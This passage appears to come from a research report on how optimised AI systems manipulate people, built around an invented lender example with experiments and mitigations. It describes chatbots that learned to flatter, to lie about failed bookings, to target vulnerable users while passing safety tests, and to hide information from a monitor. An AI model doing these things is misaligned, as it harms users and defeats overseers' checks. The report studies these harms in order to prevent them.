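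The list of vulnerabilities has been too narrow from the beginning. Tegan Cohen's *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) criticised the Commission's original proposal for protecting only groups defined by age or by physical or mental disability. She argued that the new danger in machine learning is that it can find weaknesses specific to one person. The adopted text added social and economic situations, but the list still doesn't cover a lender that predicts which customers will be too worn down to refuse an offer today. An auditor would have to bring that case under the ban on manipulative techniques.

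Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, applies whether or not a system manipulates anyone. It bans systems that evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The Act regulates ordinary credit scoring as a high-risk use rather than banning it, and the Commission's guidelines exclude credit scores that use relevant financial information from the ban.

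The cosmetic feature is irrelevant to repayment, so the commission lender can't comfortably rely on that exclusion. An auditor could argue that refusing someone a loan for not owning a useless product is unjustified treatment. The lender could reply that it uses account data to make a decision about an account, and that buying or not buying a product is hardly social behaviour. Its position would be much weaker if it also deducted points for what applicants posted online.

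## Testing what trained systems do to people

The lender's page-testing program kept the "nine in ten" wording because that wording sold more of the cosmetic feature. In this invented example, training produces manipulative behaviour and the behaviour changes what people do. A tester cannot assume either and has to establish them separately, because a system can learn to pressure people who then ignore it, and people can also be misled by a system that nobody optimised.

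Researchers mostly use simulated users to study training, since letting a system practise manipulation on thousands of real people would be unethical. To study the effects on people, they recruit real participants but usually instruct the system to manipulate them. Such experiments can show that people are susceptible, but not that a system would have learned to manipulate by itself.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

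Early work on training used very simple simulated users. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues studied learning systems that could score better by changing the population they served than by predicting it well. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh then showed that a simulated recommender trained for long-term engagement could learn to shift users' opinions so that its later recommendations would succeed, a behavior they called user tampering.

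*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on language models. It considers a company that trains its chatbot on its own users' ratings. Those ratings are free and show what customers like, but a chatbot can earn a thumbs up by flattering someone as well as by helping them.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot held many short conversations and the simulated users rated them. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. The next round used the updated chatbot. The method needs only good and bad labels, which is all that a thumbs-up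 button supplies. Like the lender's program, the chatbot learned by trial and error, without a response model or a gradient passed through the users.

There were four kinds of conversation. In one, a user told a chatbot therapist about a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported the urge. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The fourth involved political opinions.

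Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The chatbot therapist encouraged drug use, theft and violence. The booking assistant claimed to have made bookings that didn't exist, or began to question whether the user really wanted to travel. With undecided users, the chatbot left out the bad consequences of what they were considering, and many more of them went ahead. It also agreed with political views, however extreme, though it had been fairly agreeable about politics from the start.

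The simulated users approved of these replies because the researchers had designed them to. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for undecided users who chose the harmful action to always have a good experience and so rate the chatbot well. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. It does show that if such people are among the users, ordinary training will produce a chatbot that exploits their weakness, even when this requires undoing earlier safety training.

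### When only two users in a hundred are vulnerable

Most people who talk to a therapist presumably don't want encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rated sensible advice highly, and only a few were *gameable*, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The background information for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

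Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The objective rewards this because treating everybody the same way would lose approval from one group or the other. The result also held when the background information did not call the users gullible, so the chatbot could use other cues.

Targeting of this kind is easy to miss. Suppose an auditor reads 100 conversations chosen at random, and the chatbot misbehaves only with the 2% of users who are gameable. She has about a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users, and if she sees one or two, she may attribute the bad replies to chance. The trained chatbots also often scored about the same as the original model on published tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, even when every user in training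 had been gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This made little difference to the therapist's behaviour, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. A company using this safeguard could have ended up with a chatbot that looked safer but was nearly as harmful as one trained without it.

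The other approach was to have a separate language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. A veto stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the veto model was worse at catching. Elsewhere, the veto removed the blatant cases, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

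Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified encouraging a harmful urge by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. They point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so an auditor looking for intent shouldn't clear a system just because its stated reasons are kind.

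The same harms appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they aren't specific to one small model. But all of these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model might find subtler tactics, or its safety training might be harder to undo. The training also optimised over a short horizon. When the researchers optimised over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

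### A deployed case

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

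The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the cause was too much weight on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

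This is good evidence that the problem also occurs outside simulations, but weaker evidence about its cause, because the update combined several changes, including changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early view was that each may have contributed. It doesn't describe a controlled test that trains the same model with and without the ratings to isolate their effect. Flattery isn't always manipulation, but it fits the induced-mistake account when someone takes it for an honest opinion and acts on it.

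Testers can learn the most from the release test's failure. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring that approval. A model that had learned to win approval in bad ways would pass such a test more easily than an honest one. The lender would make the same mistake if it judged its "nine in ten" page by sales.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

The evidence that manipulative assistants affect real people is stronger than the evidence that training produces them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three assistants, all built on GPT-4o. The neutral assistant was instructed to serve the user. The manipulative one was instructed to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points for succeeding, 50 if the user preferred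 another harmful option and none if the user preferred the best option. The third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

Participants faced either purchasing decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. A harmful option for the fitness tracker, for example, might cost more than the user's budget, or look cheap but need a subscription. Participants rated every option out of 10, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, then rated the options again.

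The result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds that people in two groups rated the assistant's harmful option above the best one. Relative to the neutral assistant, the odds ratio for purchases was 5.24 with the manipulative assistant and 7.96 with the one that had the list of tactics. For emotional decisions, the ratios were 5.52 and 5.71. If 20% of the neutral group had preferred the harmful option, an odds ratio of 5.24 would mean that about 57% of the manipulated group did.

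Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that giving the model a list of tactics made it better at manipulating people. Even without the list, a hidden aim was enough for the model to manipulate them, so keeping textbook tactics out of a system's instructions is unlikely to prevent manipulation.

Ratings moved in an unfavourable direction even in the group that used the neutral assistant, so without that group the researchers would have blamed manipulation for the whole change. The decisions were hypothetical, and participants played users with problems that weren't their own. For ethical reasons, the study also excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, so it provides little evidence about the kind of user that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target.

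Other experiments use choices with a right answer, which avoids disputes about which option is best. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers paid to persuade had a smaller effect. In *The Illusion of Choice*, people made decisions with help from a system that looks up documents before it answers. When the researchers planted misleading documents and instructed the system to reframe the evidence, people's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points.

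A wrong answer is good evidence of harm, but we can't tell from the size of an effect whether the influence was manipulative. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot moved people substantially in both directions, and few would say it manipulated the people it led to the better fund.

### Counting attempts and counting successes

The largest of these experiments measured a model's attempts to manipulate separately from its effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The topic was a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same hidden goal, but its instructions didn't mention tactics and told it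 not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

The researchers counted eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, using another language model as the judge. In the policy conversations, the only ones they counted, 30.3% of replies contained at least one tactic when the instructions called for tactics, and 8.8% did when they didn't. To measure success, they recorded whether people changed their minds and whether they then acted, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. (The petition and the charity were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.)

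More than three times as many replies contained manipulative tactics, but they didn't work significantly better. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed more minds and won more signatures than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. In the finance and health studies, instructions to manipulate affected some outcomes but not others. A tester who only counts tactics could therefore badly misjudge how much a system affects people.

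People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way. For example, a model might appeal to guilt only after someone has started to disagree.

The control group read cards while the other participants talked with a model, so the success figures combine the effects of manipulation and conversation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people discussing investments may have engaged more deeply with the details than people reading cards, which would be learning rather than manipulation. They call their measure *persuasive* efficacy because it includes honest persuasion. A group that talked to the same model without a hidden goal would have helped separate the two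 effects.

Results from one setting also did not generalize well to others. The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. In health, the version without instructions about tactics strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, came to a similar conclusion about counting tactics. In their experiment, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in most conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, such as whether putting more money into investments is generally a good idea, even when they are risky. The researchers scored the conversations with four published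 methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Part of the reason may be that this measure ignores direction, so someone who moved away from the assistant's advice counts the same as someone it persuaded. But Shen and colleagues also used four language models as response models in this report's sense, asking them to predict each person's new rating from the conversation and the old rating. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes. Its typical error was about 20 points, while the changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so it did only slightly better than assuming that everyone changed by the average amount. Adding demographics and personality scores didn't consistently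 help.

This makes designers who hope to plan around each person's reactions somewhat less worrying, but an optimizer doesn't need to predict individuals well to target them. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target people without making any explicit predictions.

### What happens when people can see the tactics

None of these measures of belief change can distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Telling some participants what the assistant is doing can help separate the two. If the influence works only on participants who don't know about it, that is the kind of evidence needed for Strudler's test.

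Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. After the assistant's third reply, about half of them saw a notice warning that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, their interface labelled any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a labelled reply highlighted the manipulative words and showed an explanation of how the tactic might be working on the person and what aim it might serve.

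People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the assistant's aim without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, which is 78% less. People who saw the disclosures also rated the advice as more biased and trusted the assistant's intentions less.

The 12-point difference is reliable because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. The 78% is less certain. Both groups talked to the manipulative assistant, so there is no measure of how far beliefs would have moved after an honest conversation. The researchers also steered people towards topics on which their initial belief and confidence were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people give them again, even without persuasion. If a few of the 15.3 points came from that tendency, the disclosures removed more than 78% of the assistant's influence.

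The test also had no group that used the interface with an honest assistant. People who have just read that a chatbot may be manipulating them might reject good advice as well as bad, or report less change than they felt. Testers would need to show another group similar warnings on honest advice before concluding that the disclosures improved anyone's judgement.

The labels were also unusually accurate, because they came from the assistant's own plan for each reply. A regulator or a customer would have only the text. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately about which tactics were present, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs barely better than chance. This is another reason to treat counts of tactics with caution, although Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against several thousand human annotations.

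A result from Greubel and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Their chatbot was just as influential when they presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. The tasks in the two studies were too different for a firm comparison, but the disclosures also differed. A customer who knows that a bank has an interest in a choice still doesn't know which of its claims to doubt, whereas Smith and colleagues' interface pointed to the words. If the lender announced that it earns a commission on the cosmetic feature, applicants might still not realise that the feature is useless.

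### How little of this concerns scoring

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations. Neither the experiments with human participants nor the training experiments on language models tested a system that scores people. In the survey on scoring rules, people misjudged how to spend their effort despite an accurate chart, but no trained system chose that chart. The rest of the evidence on scoring rules is mostly theory and simulation.

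*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* comes closer to the use of a response model. Researchers trained language models to imitate people's moral judgements, including those of particular individuals, and selected the dilemmas on which the models disagreed most. Real participants also disagreed about those dilemmas. A designer can therefore use a learned model of human judgement to choose what to show people and get roughly the reaction the model predicts. But the researchers used the models to find questions that divide people, not to change anyone's mind, and no participant stood to lose anything by their answer.

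Some of the conversational results probably carry over to scoring. An optimizer that can treat people differently, and gains by exploiting a few of them, has the same incentive to do so whether it produces sentences or scoring weights. The effect sizes do not carry over. A chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up, while a scoring rule mostly reaches people through a page of explanation and a decision. Loan applicants also respond over months and have more at stake than participants in a half-hour study, which could make them more careful or more desperate.

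### A protocol for the lender

The lender could run a much better test of its own page than these experiments provide. It should randomly assign applicants to three groups. The first sees the page as it was before the program began optimising it. The second sees the optimised page with the "nine in ten" wording. The third, the informed group, sees the optimised page with two added sentences, one giving the dollar cost of each route to approval and the other explaining that the cosmetic feature has no bearing on repayment.

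The old page is the control, and it should differ from the new one only in what the optimisation changed. If the control group got a phone call or no explanation at all, the lender would have the same trouble as Akbulut and colleagues had with their cards. To check that the explanation worked, the lender should also ask the informed group how a given purchase would affect their score. It should keep those who answer wrongly in the results, because dropping them would leave an informed group of unusually careful people, who might have bought less of the feature anyway.

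Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the results are as follows:

| What the group saw | Bought the cosmetic feature | Buyers who later said they would do it again |
|---|---|---|
| Old page | 120 | 60 |
| Optimised page | 300 | 75 |
| Optimised page with explanation | 50 | 45 |

Optimising the page added 180 buyers, which is the effect of training. The explanation reduced the number of buyers by 250, which estimates how many bought by mistake. The 250 is larger than the 180 because the old page was already misleading some people.

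The last column comes from a follow-up some months later. The lender explains to everyone how the score worked and how the page was chosen, then asks whether they would make the same choice again. This is the best available way to separate manipulation from persuasion, because people who acted on a good reason should usually still accept it once they know why they were given it. Smith and colleagues similarly revealed the assistant's aim and had participants rate its advice again. Ratings fell both among people who had seen the disclosures and among those who had not, and on three of five questions they fell further among those who had not.

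People's later views are imperfect evidence. Someone may defend a bad purchase to avoid feeling foolish, or regret a sensible one because the lender refused her a loan for another reason. The lender should therefore report the answers together with what each group spent and how many people in it got loans. It should also ask people who didn't buy whether they wish they had. Later approval is weakest as evidence when a system has had a long time to change what someone wants, because the preference behind the approval may have come from the system.

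Testing the weights is harder than testing the page. The control would be a rule trained without the model of applicants' errors. Applicants talk to each other, so the lender should assign rules to whole branches rather than to individuals. It would also have to wait to see who repays. The test itself could harm applicants, so the lender should compensate anyone who loses money because of the rule or page they were assigned.

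An average across all applicants can hide the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose that 2% of applicants are vulnerable, and that optimising the page raises the share who buy by mistake from 5% to 80% among them but leaves it at 5% among everyone else. The overall share then rises only from 5% to 6.5%. With 1,000 applicants in each test group, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and each group contains only about 20 vulnerable people. If the lender instead recruited 200 vulnerable applicants for each group, it would almost certainly detect the effect. It should choose the subgroups before seeing the results, because searching through enough of them afterwards will turn up one that looks harmed.

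The lender can first test the system on invented applicants to decide which subgroups to recruit. If the program can show different pages to different people, the lender can feed it pairs of invented applicants who are identical except for one trait, such as a recent overdraft or a habit of applying late at night. If a trait reliably changes which page the program shows, the trial should include people with that trait.

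## Changing a design that manipulates

Suppose the trial shows that applicants buy the cosmetic feature by mistake, and the lender agrees to change its design. The version that most needs changing is the one it trained to maximise sales to applicants who misperceive the weights. In that version, the savings weight is 0.91, and an applicant who is one point short spends $137 on the cosmetic feature and still doesn't get the loan.

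The lender should first look at its objective, then at what it tells applicants, and then at its training method. An outsider can check a change of objective fairly easily, but most of the training methods need a causal model of the applicants, which few people could check.

### Taking the income out of the objective

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the system for sales and train it to predict repayment, using features that help people repay. In the simplest version, the lender drops the cosmetic feature and gives savings a weight of 1. The applicant puts $100 into her own account and gets the loan. The lender loses $137 in sales and any information the cosmetic feature provided about careful customers who already had it. The lender also has to pay for evidence that saving helps people repay.

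A lender that doesn't want to lose all its sales might try a narrower change and count only the sales that would also occur with informed applicants in its objective. This works badly, even though it seems to be what the informed-response comparison calls for. The lender would lower the savings weight to 0.71, the most profitable weight when applicants are informed. An informed applicant would then spend $138 on the feature and get her loan, but the actual applicants, who perceive 0.71 as about 0.54, would each spend $87 and still fall short.

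So the lender has to remove all income from the feature from the objective, including the part that doesn't depend on error. Even then, managers can select for income by keeping whichever retrained version sells most. And mistakes can still raise the score under an objective that counts only accuracy, because some of them keep out people who wouldn't have repaid.

### Explaining the rule, and checking that it worked

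At the current weights, a point costs $110 through savings and $444 through the cosmetic feature. The easiest remedy is to show both figures on the lender's page. If applicants understood them, they would save, and sales would fall to zero without any change to the rule.

The explanation fails if the lender keeps training its weights to increase sales, because training would then settle on 0.71 and each applicant would knowingly spend $138 on the feature. The lender would be profiting from its control over loans instead of from applicants' confusion.

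An explanation can also be accurate but unhelpful. Lenders often use *counterfactual explanations*, which tell a refused applicant what change would have got her accepted, and these are commonly judged by how small the change is. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a two-day study in which people compared pairs of changes and chose the one they would be more willing to make to get a loan. A measure that used weights learned separately for each person predicted their choices 84% of the time, and matched their preferences 34% better than standard measures such as closeness. The smallest change may therefore be one that the applicant won't make. However, the participants only said what they would do, and a lender that learned each applicant's weights could also use them to sell to that applicant more effectively.

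The lender should therefore test whether applicants understand the weights before it relies on the page. If most still misjudge them, the lender needs a simpler rule, because rewriting the page may not be enough.

### Blocking the response term

A designer can also keep the objective but block the response term during training. The training code still predicts people's reactions but treats them as fixed data when it computes the gradient, so only the direct term is left. The system still adapts to people's behaviour, but training no longer favours a rule for influencing that behaviour.

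If this process settles down, it settles on a *performatively stable* rule. Such a rule is the best one for the population it has produced: once people have reacted to it, no other rule would do better on those same people. A *performatively optimal* rule has the lowest loss when we judge every rule on the population that it would itself produce. With Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of rule θ on population D, the definitions are:

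stable: Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ

optimal: Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

For a numerical example, take a group of borrowers of whom 70% would repay if forecasts had no effect. Suppose the forecast affects the terms they get, and the actual repayment rate ends up a quarter of the way from 70% to the forecast. The average squared error has two parts, the gap between forecast and rate and the unpredictability of the outcome itself:

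squared error = (forecast − rate)² + rate × (1 − rate)

| Rule | Forecast | Repayment rate | Gap, squared | Unpredictability | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Optimal | 80% | 72.5% | 0.006 | 0.199 | 0.205 |

As in the coin example, the optimal forecast is deliberately set above the rate, here by 7.5 points. The numbers follow from a model in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025). In that model, once the forecast accounts for at least half of the outcome, the forecast with the lowest error is nearly always 0% or 100%.

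Blocking usually makes the system somewhat less accurate, as it did in most of Geary and colleagues' tests, but it gives the designer a rule that is easier to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an auditor can confirm that a rule is stable using only the data the rule produces, but to confirm that a rule is optimal, she would have to know how people would react to every alternative.

### Ignoring influence does not remove it

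A stable rule affects people, and can affect them badly, even though it may look neutral because nobody selected it for its effect on them.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find calibrated predictions, meaning that when the forecast is 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. This holds however abruptly people react to the predictions. He also proves that for yes-or-no outcomes such predictions are performatively stable, but gives an example in which they have the highest possible squared error. In the example, any forecast up to 50% makes the event one percentage point likelier than the forecast, and any forecast above 50% makes it one point less likely. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts give no information about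 what will happen. Her squared error is about 0.25, while forecasting 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.01.

That is an argument for steering, but the same example also shows its danger. If the event is repayment, a forecast of 0% leads 1% of borrowers to repay, and a forecast of 100% leads 99% to repay. Both forecasts are off by one percentage point, so a designer who minimises only error has no reason to prefer the one that leaves borrowers solvent.

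Tsoy and colleagues compare the long-run effects of the two approaches. When outcomes move towards the forecast, as with the borrowers above, a forecaster who ignores her influence eventually leaves the rate where it would have been anyway, while one who optimises over her influence shifts the rate permanently. Their example is a drug company that can count on the placebo effect. The optimal forecast exaggerates how well the drug works, which makes the drug work better, but doctors may find it harder to tell which drug is best.

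The comparison reverses when outcomes move away from the forecast, as when a prediction that a road will be clear sends drivers onto it. Suppose that without forecasts, one of two roads would be the clearer one on 70% of days, and that forecasts have the same strength as before. By Tsoy and colleagues' formulas, that share falls to 62% under the stable forecast and 62.5% under the optimal one, so the stable forecast, which ignores the forecaster's influence, changes the traffic slightly more. These results come from a simple model with one yes-or-no outcome and a linear response, but they show that leaving influence out of the calculation does not always reduce a system's influence.

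Blocking does almost nothing in the lender's case. The lender's weights affect sales only through what applicants buy, so the direct term of its gradient is zero, and training would leave the savings weight wherever it started. If the lender restarts from its old weight of 0.8, each applicant spends $100 on the cosmetic feature instead of $137 and still doesn't get a loan.

### Cutting off rewards that come later

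A system that deals with the same person repeatedly can change her now and benefit later. One way to prevent this is to reward each action only for its immediate result. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this at Google DeepMind. Each action earns its immediate reward plus a reward based on an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be in future. The overseer judges the action before seeing how it turns out, so a plan earns approval only if it makes sense to the overseer.

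In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them. The applicant's nationality affected how the simulated loans performed, and a monitor checked the rewritten text for references to it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the rewritten text and use it in the decision, while with the new method it left the nationality out of both. In another experiment, a model wrote the tests for its own code. When trained with the new method, it earned less measured reward than with ordinary training but wrote code that worked better. The models were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, far weaker than current systems, and each task had only two steps.

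A system trained with this method won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't understand. It can also still gain by misleading the overseer, and the method doesn't prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of such manipulation. The lender's page is another, because the applicant reads it and buys.

Short horizons can even make things worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises clicks today but erodes users' trust over the following weeks. A system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust. The paper reports that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people in ways that take many steps, and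 time for that influence to increase its reward. No single horizon removes the incentive to influence people in every case.

### Removing the reward for one kind of influence

Blocking the whole response term also stops a system from learning to encourage good behaviour. A more selective method lets the designer protect one part of a person's state, such as her beliefs or political views, and leave the rest of the system's influence alone. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The system then values each action as follows:

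value of an action = reward if the action had all its usual effects, except that the delicate state changes only as it would have under a default action

In this calculation, the action can't alter the delicate state, so the system gains nothing by choosing an action for its effect on it.

In their simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates what the short way would earn if the person were still standing there, which is nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way, so it still responds to the person's position but has no reason to change it.

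The other experiment simulated a recommender and treated users' preferences as delicate, but allowed the system to influence their loyalty to the platform. The path-specific objective left accuracy almost unchanged and added less than 15% to training time. It slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics.

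Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the protected state is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove this. Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe such methods as hiding an incentive from a system rather than removing it. The system optimises as if it couldn't affect part of the user, although it still can.

The designer must also have a causal model of the people involved, measure things like beliefs, and decide which parts of a person deserve protection. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't establish the effects the method relies on, so she needs a simulation or further assumptions.

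She must also choose the default. She can simulate a policy that she trusts, use a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or freeze the state where it is. In the recommender experiment, all three gave similar results. If the lender freezes applicants' beliefs as they were at the old weight of 0.8, its calculation assumes that applicants always believe the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and that they spend $100 on the cosmetic feature whatever the lender does. The lender then no longer has a reason to move the weight to 0.91, but it also has no reason to correct applicants' beliefs.

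### Penalising unwanted change

A penalty can also discourage side effects, because it applies to a change in people whether or not the system gains from it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked out how a designer might estimate the change to penalize before releasing a recommender. She trains a model on users' past choices, uses it to simulate how their preferences would change under the new system, and compares that with how they would have changed anyway.

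Nobody can observe how people's preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence, so the researchers used a recommender that picks items at random to approximate this, and called the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*. Their penalised system scores the items users choose by their current preferences (ordinary engagement), their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed naturally. It maximises the sum of the three scores.

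| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system drove the simulated users towards a narrow set of preferences that made their choices easier to predict. What they ended up choosing had no value under their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this and raised the sum of the scores from 6.33 to 16.05.

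Engagement fell by almost 30%, a loss the researchers call slight but few companies would accept unless forced to. The rise in the total is also less impressive than it looks, because only the penalised system was trained on that total. When the researchers relied on the learned model of users, as a real company would have to, they estimated the harmful, unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36, though the estimates still ranked the systems correctly. All the users were simulated, in a setting designed to reward manipulation.

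The hardest part is choosing the baseline. Using people's initial preferences penalizes the system for teaching them anything. A random feed allows for change, but it is an odd stand-in for life without a recommender, and Farquhar and colleagues' experiment shows that it has effects of its own. Change that would have happened without the system isn't always good, either.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a cap on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences relative to a baseline policy. The limit on speed is useful because it gives people time to notice and object, but the designer still has to pick the baseline. The paper also reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so a survey meant to measure the baseline may alter it.

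The lender's case shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the lender keeps its sales objective but deducts $2 for every dollar by which an applicant's spending on the cosmetic feature differs from the baseline. If the baseline is the $100 she spent under the old weights, the lender goes back to 0.8 and sells her $100 worth. If the baseline is what she would have bought without any scoring rule, which is nothing, every sale lowers the lender's objective. It then raises the savings weight past about 0.915, where even applicants who misperceive the weights switch to saving.

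A penalty on every dollar that applicants move, including money they save, would backfire. The lender would choose the rule that makes applicants move the least money, and that rule puts all the weight on the cosmetic feature, so that a point costs $40.

### When the system can change what people want

All these methods compare a person with some other version of herself, so they depend on which version's judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues (2024) address this question by treating a person's preferences as a state that the system can alter, and comparing eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

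In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates this at −100 beforehand, but afterwards he rates each further piece of conspiracy content at +100. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at each step, converting him produces a positive total from the third step onwards. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves his original wishes pushes him to become one and keeps him one, even though he comes to hate the life.

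| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is fine if she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in her early views, or make her miserable for their sake |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become anyway | It can't help her do better than that, and may still harm her |
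| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if she changes only as she would have anyway | Often the system may do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The version of her that the designer thinks is right | The designer has to be right |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the system could bring about | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

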